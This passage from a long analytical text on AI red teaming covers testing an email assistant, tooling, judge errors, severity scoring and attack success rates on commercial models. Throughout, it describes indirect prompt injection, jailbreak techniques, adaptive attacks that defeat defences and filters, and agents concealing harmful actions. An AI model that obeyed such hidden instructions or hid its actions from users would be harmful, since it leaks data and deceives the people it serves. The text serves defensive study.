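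Most builders can't afford several specialists, and a central team that serves many products has to decide which products to leave out. Sinha and colleagues found that the research literature is split between people who attack models and people who attack everything else, and the team can reproduce that split if it hires from only one side.

Practitioners differ in what they mean by "red teaming". *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) found two main ideas of what it is, depending on practitioners' disciplinary training and research background. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China who do or manage red teaming and found a similar range. Testers at outsourcing firms talked about simulating hackers, while employees of technology companies were more likely to describe evaluating how a system responded. One team's exercises included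 floods of users and poor network connections, which mainly test reliability.

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) likewise reports that the field has no agreed scope, structure or criteria for assessing results. Citing earlier research, it adds that most testing is limited to English and that most AI experts fail to consider insiders. A team with those habits would miss a jailbreak in a less common language, as well as the resentful data labellers in the survey by Grosse and colleagues.

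Companies that rent their models often rely on the supplier for security. Ten of the 28 organisations that Kumar and colleagues interviewed used machine learning as a ready-made service, and one respondent expected the provider to supply "robust algorithms and platforms". This is reasonable for some weaknesses. A supplier can test for jailbreaks once on behalf of thousands of customers, and is usually the only party that can retrain the underlying model.

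The supplier does not test the finished product. It can measure how often its model obeys instructions hidden in an email, but it may not know that the builder has allowed the assistant to send replies without approval. Under the Coalition for Secure AI's framework, the builder is accountable for limiting what the assistant can reach, so a builder that relies entirely on the supplier's tests leaves those limits untested.

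Most builders will need a combination of people to test a model, and the evidence conflicts on how closely those people should work together. Mink and colleagues want companies to stop isolating their machine-learning and security teams from each other. A participant in the survey by Kakkad and colleagues recommended purple teaming, in which attackers and defenders work jointly. But a researcher told Ren and colleagues that testers who know how a model was trained look for flaws suggested by the training, and that they fall into the developers' "defense trap" and become less creative.

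This seems to contradict the finding of Nasr and colleagues that attackers do best when they know the defence. I think the two are compatible, but only if testers use that knowledge to defeat the defence and don't adopt its designers' assumptions about where it is weak. One company in the study by Ren and colleagues mixed the two kinds of tester by recruiting particularly aggressive users and placing them among its professional red teamers to disrupt the product.

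### When managers want the defenders to win

The same interviews show how a company can employ a red team and still learn little from it, but they have clear limits. Ren and colleagues found the 17 participants through social networks and referrals. Five were university researchers, and more than half had under a year's experience. Most tested for harmful content, in a country with its own content rules, and the accounts of what managers did come mainly from the testers. Still, the pressures participants describe could arise wherever testing could delay a release.

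Eleven participants said red teaming began only after developers had built the software, and four said it started just before public release. By then, a serious finding means expensive rework. One outsourced tester recalled that, on the fifth day of an exercise, his boss hinted that the red team should let the blue team (the defenders) win to avoid trouble later.

Another outsourced tester worked on weather prediction software. His team used it to fabricate news of weather disasters, and the company's leaders at first thought the results might make good social media promotion. The testers also got into the back-end systems and paused the sensors that fed the model, exploiting a flaw in the architecture that the defenders could not fix. The leaders, now furious, ordered the testers to stop.

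A company can also narrow the test in advance. At one social media platform, each tester monitored an assigned set of keywords, and the team's discussions did not go beyond them. An expert testing a government chatbot received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms and wrote prompts to see whether the chatbot would repeat them. A model can pass such a test and still give dangerous advice in words that are not on the list. An engineer at an e-commerce company said the company would aim to be "the second least" compliant in its industry because regulators were unlikely to single it out.

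One manager told testers to use their imagination and skip any attack already documented online, since the engineers would have defended against it. This is bad advice for testing a model, because small variations on known attacks often work and retraining can bring old failures back, though it might save time with ordinary software.

Red teams also tended to be smaller and more junior than the teams they faced. In one government project, six junior testers worked against 17 senior engineers, and another red team consisted of four part-time interns. Automation could offset some of this disadvantage. Of the 15 red teamers interviewed, 11 had high hopes for automated tools but did not rely on the ones available. One tester had more success using ChatGPT to rewrite scraped misinformation into many convincing versions. After his colleagues adopted the method, the red team began to lead the exercises.

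The work can also be distressing. Testers spent long periods labelling violent or pornographic output, and most of their companies offered no formal psychological support. At one company, men who objected to reviewing pornography moved to other work or left, and managers gradually gave the task to women. A company that treats testers this way will struggle to keep experienced ones.

Ren and colleagues recommend involving red teams throughout development, while the design is still easy to change. Kumar and colleagues had earlier proposed running automated attacks on the model whenever developers change the code, as many companies already do with conventional security checks. Both measures would reveal problems sooner, when they are easier to fix. But neither would give the testers any say over the release, so a manager who wanted the model to pass could still overrule them.

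## How does an AI red team test a product?

An AI red team usually starts with the damage an attacker could do and works backwards to the attacks that would cause it. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) explains how Microsoft's team does this, based on more than 80 operations covering over 100 products that the team had completed by October 2024. *How Google Does It* (Fabian and Rosenblatt, 2026) gives a shorter account of Google's team. Both companies are describing their own staff, so the accounts are better evidence of how the teams work than of how many flaws they miss.

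Suppose the builder of the email assistant has a small red team, and the next version will send routine replies without asking. The team has three weeks to attack it before release.

### Choosing the harm and describing the attacker

Bullwinkel and colleagues choose the harm first because a search that starts from attack techniques is less likely to find anything that matters in practice. To choose it, they consider what the system can do and where people will use it. The same language model can help a novelist or summarise patients' records, and a failure does far more harm in the second job. The team can also skip attacks that depend on abilities the model lacks. For example, a small model that cannot read base64, a standard way of writing data as letters and digits, cannot follow instructions hidden in it. Larger models, which often can read base64, also tend to follow instructions more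 closely, which makes them more useful but may make them easier to jailbreak.

The email assistant can read a mailbox, fetch documents and send mail. The team therefore picks two harms: confidential mail leaving the company, and an employee clicking a malicious link that the assistant put in a summary. Both depend on what the assistant can access. According to Fabian and Rosenblatt, the vast majority of AI security problems appear only when a company builds the model into a product that can act or see sensitive information.

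Google's team next writes down who the attacker is, what they can do and what they want. In this case, the attacker is a scammer who knows an employee's email address and wants to read about a planned acquisition. The scammer has no account with the builder and cannot see the model's parameters, the system prompt or the assistant's summaries. This rules out a white-box attack, and trial and error will be slow unless the scammer can tell from the assistant's replies what worked.

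Microsoft's team also plays users who mean no harm. In one operation, its testers posed as distressed users of a chatbot, including one who had lost a loved one. Bullwinkel and colleagues think harmful content is probably worse when an ordinary user comes across it by accident than when someone deliberately extracts it, yet most research assumes a hostile user. On the email assistant, a tester might play a tired employee who asks for "the file we sent them" and gets another client's contract attached to the reply.

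The team records each attack under five headings that Microsoft uses: the system under test, the actor, the techniques, the weakness that lets them work, and the impact. Filled in for two attacks on the email assistant, the scheme looks like this:

| | Hidden instruction | Malicious attachment |
|---|---|---|
| System | The assistant, its mailbox access and its sending tool | The builder's server that opens attachments |
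| Actor | A scammer with an employee's address | The same scammer |
| Technique | Indirect prompt injection | A file that makes the server request internal addresses |
| Weakness | The model obeys text in emails, and the assistant can send mail outside the company unapproved | An outdated software library, on a server that can reach the internal network |
| Impact | The scammer receives confidential mail | The scammer reaches internal systems |

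Separating a weakness from its impact is useful because one weakness can lead to several impacts. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe an email assistant tricked by a hidden instruction into showing a malicious link. The same weakness might cause the victim to lose data or install malware, depending on the link. A weakness may also need more than one fix, as both weaknesses in the table do.

### Rules of engagement

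Before anyone attacks, the team agrees on what it may not do. Google's red teamers may attack only systems, services and devices that its parent company, Alphabet, fully owns and manages. They may not bribe, threaten or coerce anyone. They may never access real customer data, even when they find a flaw that would let them. To keep the exercise realistic, they set up synthetic accounts to attack.

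The builder's team does the same with a dozen invented employees, whose mailboxes contain messages about a fictitious acquisition. It puts a unique phrase in each confidential message so that any leak is easy to recognise. If the assistant runs on a rented model, the team also needs to check that the supplier's terms allow the exercise, because the builder has no right to attack the supplier's servers without permission.

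Google's testers must keep a detailed log of everything they do. This record of exactly what happened protects live systems and the testers, and helps the defenders tell the exercise from a real attack. Afterwards, the two sides compare the log with what the defenders noticed and missed. When testing a language model, testers also need a record of the exact text the model received, because without it they may never be able to reproduce a failure.

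### Attacking by hand

The team now lists the routes to each harm. The scammer's instructions could arrive in the body of an email, an attachment, a calendar invitation or a shared document that the assistant fetches. The scammer might also ignore the model and look for an unprotected log database. Some routes need both conventional and AI specialists. At Google, the conventional red team may first break into an internal system so that the AI red team can attack from there. When testing the email assistant, a conventional tester could get into a client's shared folder and leave a document for the assistant to find.

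Early attempts are usually simple. A tester sends one of the synthetic employees an ordinary-looking email that asks the assistant to forward the acquisition thread. The assistant summarises the request but doesn't forward anything. The tester rewrites the email to resemble a company procedure, then moves the text into an attachment, then tries another language. Fabian and Rosenblatt compare this work to social engineering, the manipulation of people into breaking security rules, and say that many of the attacks need no advanced mathematics.

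Bullwinkel and colleagues found that basic techniques often work as well as gradient-based ones, and sometimes better. Gradient-based attacks, the white-box kind that calculate which change to make, need a lot of computing and usually full access to the model, which most commercial services do not give, while basic techniques need neither. For example, one image-reading model usually refused when Microsoft's testers typed a request for help with illegal activity, but often complied when they placed the malicious instructions on an image.

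Criminals seem to prefer simple methods too. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite a study of 100 web pages that had apparently evaded a phishing detector. The attackers had used tricks such as cropping, masking or stretching a logo. In SC Media's *An inside look at Microsoft's AI Red Team*, Ram Shankar Siva Kumar, who founded the team and led the 2020 interview study of 28 organisations, describes a search of jailbreak forums. His team found no algorithmically generated attack text, while hand-written jailbreaks were common. The search is good evidence of what people share, but a well-funded attacker has no reason to post a working method on a public forum. Microsoft's team also gives no success rates for the two kinds of attack, so its comparison rests on the testers' experience.

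A simple technique can be one step in an elaborate attack. In one Microsoft operation, testers used prompt injections in a less common language to learn the names of a product's internal functions. They then hid instructions that made the model write a script, which called those functions and extracted users' private data when it ran. A team that only graded the model's answers might have recorded the leaked function names as a minor finding and not tested further.

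Some of the most useful findings don't involve the model. Microsoft's team tested an AI product for processing video and found that it used an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common video library. An attacker could upload a specially made file that caused the server to request addresses on the company's internal network. This attack, called server-side request forgery, uses a trusted server to reach internal systems that the attacker cannot reach directly. The developers updated FFmpeg and moved it to an isolated environment with no access to network resources. The email assistant's attachment server could have the same flaw, and retraining the model would not fix it.

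### Automating the variations

On the fourth day, one version of the forwarding email works. The tester sends it ten times to identical mailboxes, and the assistant forwards the thread three times. The team now wants to know which other wordings work, and how often. A person would need weeks to find out, so the team automates the search with a loop:

1. An attacker model receives the goal and a description of the target, and writes an attempt.
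2. A program delivers the attempt to the target and collects the response.
3. A judge, often another language model, decides whether the response meets the goal.
4. The attacker model sees the response and the verdict, then writes a better attempt.

The loop stops when the judge reports a success or the budget runs out.

Microsoft's team built PyRIT, an open-source framework, to run attacks like this. It supplies sets of starting prompts, converters that rewrite a prompt (by encoding it, for instance), several ready-made attack strategies and tools for scoring the results. One of the strategies, Crescendo, starts with a harmless conversation and escalates gradually. PyRIT can use versions of powerful models without the usual safety restrictions as the attacker. Bullwinkel and colleagues write that PyRIT has shifted their work from fully manual testing to manual testing with automated support.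 People still choose which harm to test for and design attacks that cross several parts of a product.

A red-teaming tool may find no vulnerabilities only because the tool is weak. *AVISE* (Lempinen, Kemppainen and Raesalmi, 2026) compares several such tools. Citing earlier evaluations, it reports that PyRIT needs a lot of careful prompt writing and has fairly low success rates when an attack gets only one message. Another tool, garak, relies heavily on fixed lists of attacks, a kind of test that adaptive attackers defeat.

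Lempinen and colleagues developed a framework called AVISE and used it to automate a jailbreak in which the user claims to want to prevent a crime and asks for details that would help. They chose 25 conversation templates from an earlier study and added an attacker model to adapt them. All nine recent language models they tested were vulnerable to some degree. Because a model's answers vary, the framework lets users repeat the whole test as many times as their resources allow.

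### When the judge is wrong

The judge in AVISE was 92% accurate, but a judge with that accuracy can overstate the attack success rate when few attacks succeed. Suppose a judge is right 92% of the time on both successful and failed attacks, and 1% of attempts succeed. In 10,000 attempts, the judge correctly flags 92 of the 100 successes but also wrongly flags 792 of the 9,900 failures. The team would report an attack success rate of 8.8%, almost nine times the true rate, and only about one in ten flagged responses would be a real success.

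The error grows if the attacker gets many tries at each goal and the team counts the goal as met if any response is flagged. With the same judge, an attack that never works would still get at least one false flag in 50 tries about 98% of the time, assuming the judge's errors are independent. They probably aren't, since a judge tends to repeat its mistakes on similar text, so the real figure would be lower. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) describes this way of counting as standard and shows that it can change how attacks rank. In one comparison, best-of-N, which makes many attempts, looked like the best attack. It ranked worst after the researchers multiplied each attack's success rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged responses that are actually harmful.

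They recommend collecting several flagged responses for each goal rather than stopping at the first. If half of flagged responses are real successes and errors are independent, one flagged response has a 50% chance of being real, while three have an 87.5% chance of including at least one real success. Three responses are also few enough for a person to read.

Judges can also err in the other direction. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) cites an experiment in which a judge that looked for fixed phrases gave one jailbreak a success rate of zero on every model, while a different judge put the rate as high as 43% on some of the same models. In another experiment, a rule-based judge found that a jailbreak worked on 24% of attempts against Claude Haiku and 40% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A judge based on ChatGPT reversed the order, giving 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet. Those models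 are now old, but the problem lies in the judging. A buyer looking for the safer model would have chosen Haiku based on the first judge's results and Sonnet based on the second's.

A language model used as a judge can also be manipulated by an attack, since it has to read hostile text. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) found that attackers could inflate judges' scores, and that a judge's robustness depended heavily on the model used and the wording of its instructions. In an automated loop, the attacker model keeps whatever the judge scores highly, so it may learn attacks that work on the judge instead of the product.

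The builder's team can avoid most of these problems for the forwarding attack by searching the scammer's test inbox for the unique phrase, which shows whether the mail left the company without relying on a model's opinion. Other goals require more judgment, such as deciding whether a summary is misleading enough to make an employee pay a false invoice. Bullwinkel and colleagues use model judges for simple questions, such as whether a response contains hate speech, and human experts for fields like medicine and cybersecurity. When they tested an image generator for gender bias, they generated 50 images from each prompt and labelled them by hand.

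### Rating the severity

The team has more findings than the product team can fix before release, so it has to rank them. Microsoft's *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* (2023) introduced a table for this purpose, meant for both the company's engineers and outside researchers. In the version of November 2024, Microsoft rates a prompt injection by what it achieves:

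- It is Critical if the attacker can take another user's data, or perform privileged actions as that user, without the user doing anything.
- It is Important if the user has to do something first, such as click a link.
- If it only changes what the model writes, Microsoft treats it as a content issue and assesses it separately.

The forwarding attack would be Critical if the assistant processes new mail automatically. An attack that steals data through a malicious link in a summary would be Important, because the employee has to click the link. Getting the assistant to reveal its system prompt is out of scope. The table uses the same three levels for adversarial examples, while data poisoning ranges from Critical to Low depending on whether the poisoned model affects other people or only the attacker. Microsoft also considers how easy a flaw is to exploit.

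Most of the software industry instead uses the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which scores a vulnerability from 0 to 10. The score depends on a short list of factors, including whether the attacker can work over a network, how complex the attack is, whether the attacker needs an account or some action by the victim, and how much the attack damages confidentiality, integrity and availability.

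CVSS fits the forwarding attack badly because it has no field for how often an attack succeeds, and the email works three times in ten. The attack works over a network, needs no account and no action by the victim, and badly damages confidentiality. Under version 3.1 of CVSS, that gives 7.5 ("high") if the tester marks the attack's complexity as low, and 5.9 ("medium") if the tester marks it as high. CVSS fits a jailbreak even worse. If the assistant writes a convincing scam for a dishonest employee, the victims are strangers, and the builder's own system loses no data and keeps running. A tester who applied the fields strictly could score the jailbreak at zero.

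Mansour Bahar and Wazan (2024), in *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks*, applied CVSS and three other schemes to 56 published attacks on language models, eight from each of seven types. They had three language models assign the scores, then averaged the results and checked the models' reasoning. The scores varied too little to help a team decide what to fix first. Averaging may have hidden some real differences, so the study supports but does not prove the criticism that CVSS is a poor way to prioritize these attacks.

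To fill the gap, OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, is developing AIVSS, a scoring system for agents. An early version supplemented CVSS with measures such as the agent's autonomy and the chance that an attacker could change its goals, according to Huang in *Decoding the Future of AI Security*. Version 0.8 appeared in March 2026.

In mid-2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published a draft scale that rates jailbreaks from 0 to 4. It covers only jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. A reviewer scores how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have, how many different tasks it works on, how easily someone can turn it into a working attack, and how easily they can find it. If the first score is zero, the others don't count. Reviewers may raise the calculated level but not lower it.

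Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* notes that Anthropic modelled the scale on CVSS, but the two treat time differently. A CVSS base score is meant to stay the same. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbroken model that finds Log4Shell, a flaw in a widely used software library. This would have been severe in December 2021, assuming no other tool could find the flaw. Today every scanner detects it, so the same output rates zero. A builder that uses such a scale has to review old ratings, which can go down as well as up.

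### Why a model rarely gets a CVE number

When testers find a flaw in ordinary software, it usually gets a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) identifier, so that people can refer to it unambiguously and scanners can look for it. The CVE Program defines a vulnerability, in a passage quoted in the Erlang Ecosystem Foundation's guidance, as a weakness in the "computational logic" of software or hardware that harms confidentiality, integrity or availability when someone exploits it.

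NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that a model's susceptibility to attack should almost never receive a CVE identifier. An identifier is useful if it points to a particular flaw that someone can fix. Adversarial examples and jailbreaks affect models in general, so an identifier for one model would add nothing to what is already known. NVIDIA makes one exception, for a model in which an attacker has planted a backdoor by poisoning the training data. That model is a specific, compromised file, and users need to know whether they have it.

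On this view, the forwarding flaw is in the assistant, because its builder let it send mail outside the company without approval. The CVE Board (2025) seems to agree. In October 2025 it discussed a working group's draft guidance, which emphasised that most such problems arise in applications rather than in models. Prompt injection flaws in applications do receive identifiers, and CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, lists 29 vulnerabilities of this type. One lets users read a chat assistant's system prompt, a finding that Microsoft would not rate.

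NVIDIA supplies both models and the software that runs them, so its argument doesn't just shift blame to others. But it leaves a gap when many products share a model. Suppose 50 builders use the same model and it becomes easier to hijack after an update. Each builder might eventually get a CVE for its own product, but when one did, nothing in the system would prompt the other 49 to check theirs. Suppliers' rules for reporting flaws can make this worse. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) found seven AI vendors that excluded some attacks as expected model behaviour.

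### Fixing and retesting

At Microsoft, the red team only identifies risks, and the product teams have the resources to fix them. This keeps the testers from judging their own fixes. Because the testers must persuade people who did not see the attack, a good report gives the exact steps, the share of attempts that worked, the weakness and the likely damage. Google's team writes up its results as narratives that follow the attack from start to finish, and shares them with the teams concerned.

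For the forwarding attack, the product team asks the supplier to train the model against the successful emails. The team also changes the assistant so that any message to an address outside the company waits for the employee's approval. Bullwinkel and colleagues advise builders to assume that a language model given untrusted input can produce any output, including private information from its input. The approval step matters more than the training because it still works under that assumption, provided that ordinary code enforces it and the model cannot switch it off.

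The red team then attacks the new version. It repeats the old emails but spends most of its time on attacks designed for the new defence. The model still obeys some of the emails, but the forwarded thread now waits in a queue for an employee's approval. The queue is long, and a busy employee may approve everything in it without reading, so the tester rewrites the attack to make the outgoing message look routine. Because fixes can create new weaknesses like this one, Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend several rounds of attack and repair, a method Microsoft used on its Phi-3 models. They suggest that continuous purple teaming may work better still.

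Testing can't continue indefinitely, so the usual aim in security, which Bullwinkel and colleagues adopt, is to make an attack cost more than the attacker would gain. That gain is hard to judge for the email assistant. One false invoice wouldn't justify three weeks of work, but the scammer can reuse a working email against every customer the builder has.

### Is it security theatre?

In 2024, Feffer and colleagues asked in the subtitle of *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* whether the practice was a "silver bullet or security theater", the latter being a measure that makes people feel safer without making them much safer. Spelda and Stritecky (2025), in *Security practices in AI development*, cite them for the point that red teaming is not a well-defined practice, which practitioners also report. Two companies can therefore both say they red-teamed a product when one spent an afternoon typing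 rude questions and the other spent three weeks on something like the exercise above.

Spelda and Stritecky also argue that even excellent testing cannot guarantee that a system is reliable. Simple software already has too many possible paths to test them all, so testers try a sample and infer how reliable the rest is. That inference depends on assumptions nobody can check about where errors lie in the untested paths. Testers face the same problem with a language model's responses, and a worse one if the model has a backdoor, because it may behave perfectly until after release. Policymakers want a guarantee that red teaming cannot provide. Spelda and Stritecky think companies respond with public displays of responsible testing, which make their safety claims acceptable but do not make them true.

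Microsoft's practitioners concede much of this. Bullwinkel and colleagues accept that there is reason for "a healthy dose of skepticism", and call it unrealistic to expect technical advances alone to guarantee safety. Kumar writes in SC Media that no system is foolproof. They defend red teaming on the grounds that it makes attacks take more resources. They compare prompt injection with buffer overflows, a type of memory error that was a widespread problem in software in the early 2000s. Developers never eliminated those errors, but layers of protection have made them much less of a problem.

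The comparison is optimistic, because some protections against buffer overflows enforce fixed rules about memory, and no one has found an equivalent rule for language. The evidence better supports the more modest claim that red-team exercises are not just for show. A red team found a flaw in FFmpeg that an attacker could have used, and the developers fixed it as a result.

Bullwinkel and colleagues do not answer the complaint about public claims. They describe five cases in useful detail, but do not say how many flaws the 80 operations found, how serious the flaws were, or how many remained when the products went on sale. Perhaps most were fixed, but a customer who hears that a product has been red-teamed cannot tell. The customer also does not know which harms the team chose to test for, what access its imagined attacker had, or whether anyone attacked the product again after the repairs.

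## How often do attacks on commercial models succeed?

A single hidden instruction rarely hijacks the strongest models of 2026, working less than once in 100 tries on one standard set of attacks. But in November 2026, researchers at Google DeepMind reported that AI attackers with a few hundred tries had hijacked the company's newest model in a third of their test scenarios. Both figures can be right, because an attack success rate depends on who is attacking, how many tries they get, what protects the model and what the testers count as success.

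### Two public competitions

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models, invited the public to attack AI agents for a month in the spring of 2025. The UK government's AI Security Institute and several developers sponsored the event. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models acting as agents in 44 simulated deployments. An attempt succeeded if the agent broke one of its rules, for instance by showing a user another patient's medical records. An automated judge gave the first verdict, and experts could review appeals.

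More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, including at least one against every model for every type of forbidden behaviour. Indirect prompt injection, which email assistants are exposed to, worked best. It succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% when attackers typed to the agent directly. For forbidden actions, the rates were 36.8% and 4.2%.

Gray Swan's next competition, the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, dealt only with hidden instructions. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports 271,588 attempts by 464 people on 13 models. Attackers saw the whole conversation up to the injection and knew exactly which action to cause, which is more than a real scammer would usually know. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent also hid the harm in its final reply. For example, a marketing email might tell an assistant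 to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the user's summary.

The share of attack attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.5% on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attackers succeeded at least once against Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios, and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37.

The 12.7% overall rate from the 2025 competition is a share of user sessions, and one session can contain many attempts, so it can't be compared directly with these single-digit figures. Dividing successes by attempts gives about 3.4% for the 2025 competition and 3.2% for the Arena. Even these rates provide little evidence of whether agents became more or less safe, because the Arena's attackers had a harder goal and different targets.

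The Arena also showed that attacks on one model can work on others. Dziemian and colleagues took 44 attacks that had broken Opus 4.5 and replayed them on the other models, where they succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time, depending on the model. Attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, never worked on Opus 4.5. One template, which told the agent it was inside a simulation, succeeded with small changes in 21 scenarios and on nine models. An attacker can therefore develop an attack on a strong model and reuse it on products built with weaker ones.

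### Automated attackers with many tries

Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 defences, and adaptive attacks succeeded far more often than fixed ones against some of them. Fixed attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against prompt sandwiching and a similar method, spotlighting, which marks the trusted text. An adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. The success rate against Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injection, rose from 2% with fixed attacks to 96% with adaptive ones. Google's commercial filter, Model Armor, failed more than 90% of the time, and the most resistant detector, PIGuard, failed 71% of the time. The search beat MELON 76% of the time even without knowledge of the defence, and 95% of the time with it.

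A year later, *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) described a stronger attacker built at Google DeepMind. Each of the 100 scenarios gave an agent an ordinary task, such as booking a tutoring session, and placed the attacker's text in the result of the last tool call. The attacker had to make the agent do something harmless but unrelated, such as recording a blood pressure reading, with almost exactly the right details. Sixteen copies of an attacker model worked in eight teams, shared notes and had up to 320 tries between them. The researchers switched off the filters around Google's models.

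The attackers hijacked Gemini 4 Argon, Google's newest model, in 34 scenarios, 13 of them within the first 150 tries. They hijacked Gemini 3.8 Flash in 90 scenarios. They also hijacked three recent open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameters, in 99 scenarios each (Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash).

Harmless goals probably made the test harder for the models. A model that has mistaken a stranger's text for an instruction may still refuse to send the stranger a password, because the request resembles theft. A request for a blood pressure reading has no such warning sign. Kurakin and colleagues chose harmless goals for this reason, and they point out that an attacker can combine harmless steps to cause harm. Google has no obvious reason to exaggerate the weakness of its own best model, so this result is more persuasive than a developer's report of its own success.

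### What developers report about their newest models

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Anthropic claims that Fable's safeguards against misuse block about 55% fewer requests than the previous version's but are as robust. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, which was released in September, states that the model matched or outperformed Opus 5 on every prompt injection test reported.

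Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that an attacker has a 0.2% chance of succeeding against Opus 5 with one attempt and a 2.0% chance within 15. On the same test, the 15-attempt figure was 16.5% for Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to TechFeed, Anthropic developed the test with Gray Swan and the British and American government institutes, and it uses 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios. It replaced a benchmark from the 2025 competition on which Claude models had reached nearly perfect scores.

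One reason for caution is that Anthropic helped design the test. Another is that the Arena's organisers give each participating developer the attacks that worked on its own models. This helps developers fix weaknesses, but a developer that trains on those attacks may improve more against similar attacks than against new ones.

In OpenAI's tests of jailbreaks for cyberattacks, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A model that refused everything would score 100%, so a refusal rate is hard to interpret without the rate at which the model complies with harmless requests. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives both figures for the company's open-weight model, which refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests and complies with 81.5% of harmless ones.

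OpenAI's prompt-injection results on GPT-5.6 follow the pattern of the 2025 competition. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that attacks typed into the chat rarely worked, but attacks that arrived through tools and outside content succeeded more often. Kurakin and colleagues report that attacks saved from the Arena succeeded less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models in Google's own tests, but their new attacker succeeded far more often.

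### Images, malware and copied models

Image classifiers are easier to measure because the tester can fix *ε*, the largest change the attacker may make. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks models by robust accuracy, which is the share of test images that a model still labels correctly under a standard set of attacks. For CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the attacker may change each colour value by up to 8 steps out of 255. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) reported a model with a robust accuracy of about 74%, which labelled about 94% of unaltered images correctly. Later work that year raised the record for robust accuracy to about 75%.

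This is a large improvement on the ordinary networks that Sutton and colleagues could fool on about 90% of images. Still, a model built for robustness got a quarter of the images wrong under changes that most people would barely notice. The leaderboard ranks research models, so it indicates what defenders can achieve, not how a particular face recognition product performs.

The best-known attack on a commercial detector dates from 2019. Skylight Cyber, a security firm, studied a copy of Cylance's antivirus product, which used machine learning to score files, and found that it treated a popular video game as safe. The firm added text from the game to the end of malicious programs, which still ran. Skylight Cyber reported in *Cylance, I Kill You!* that the trick worked on close to 90% of 384 malicious files. A bank's fraud detector is harder to study this way because an outsider has no copy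 of it and each trial may lose the attacker an account or a payment.

Useful measures of model extraction are the number of queries or amount of money it takes and the quality of the copy. In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) copied a simple digit recogniser on Amazon's platform almost perfectly with 650 queries. Modern language models are far too large to copy this way, but in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered one complete layer from each of two small OpenAI models for less than $20.

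Companies now worry more about others copying their models' behaviour. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges to train their own models on Claude's answers. Help Net Security reports that this practice, called illicit distillation, was still a concern when Anthropic released its November models. The February figures come from a competitor of the accused developers, and they measure how much copying Anthropic says it detected, not how closely the new models resemble Claude.

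### What moves the numbers

Measured success rates for attacks on Opus 4.5 range from 0.5% to 63%, depending on which attacks are counted and how many attempts the attacker gets. In the Arena, attackers succeeded in 0.5% of all their attempts on it, including failed experiments and attempts by beginners. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed 2,679 attacks that had already worked on at least one model, 2.5% worked on Opus 4.5. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports higher rates on another Gray Swan benchmark, made up of very strong attacks: 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for 100.

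Good filters can matter as much as the model. Anthropic tested Opus 4.5 in its browser product with an automated attacker that had 100 attempts per environment. Without filters or other safeguards, 8.0% of the attacks succeeded. The product's original safeguards reduced this only to 7.6%, while improved ones reduced it to 1.4%. A customer told only that a product "has safeguards" doesn't know which result to expect.

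Attack success rates also depend on the product built around the model, so buyers can't rely on a test of one product to judge another. VentureBeat reports that all 200 attempts on Claude Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment failed. When the same model operated a graphical interface, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded. Attackers succeeded at least once within 200 attempts 78.6% of the time, or 57.1% with safeguards on.

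Attack success rates also depend on how success is defined. The Arena counted an attack only if the model carried out the harmful action and concealed it. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in roughly 16% of attempts and hid it in about half of those cases. Opus 4.5 hid it in about a quarter of its cases. Counting every harmful action would have roughly doubled Gemini's success rate and roughly quadrupled Opus's, to about 2%. Unconcealed actions still matter to the owner of the email assistant, because a stolen contract is a loss even if the assistant mentions it afterwards.

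Programs seem to have overtaken people at attacking models within a year. In 2025, on a subset of the tests by Nasr and colleagues, people always succeeded, while the automated search succeeded only 69% of the time. By late 2026, Kurakin and colleagues thought people had nearly run out of new attacks on the strongest models, while their own program kept finding them. Starting without a list of known tricks, the program still failed against Gemini 3.8 Flash in 35% of scenarios after 150 tries. When it could save successful methods and reuse them in later scenarios, it failed in only 5%.

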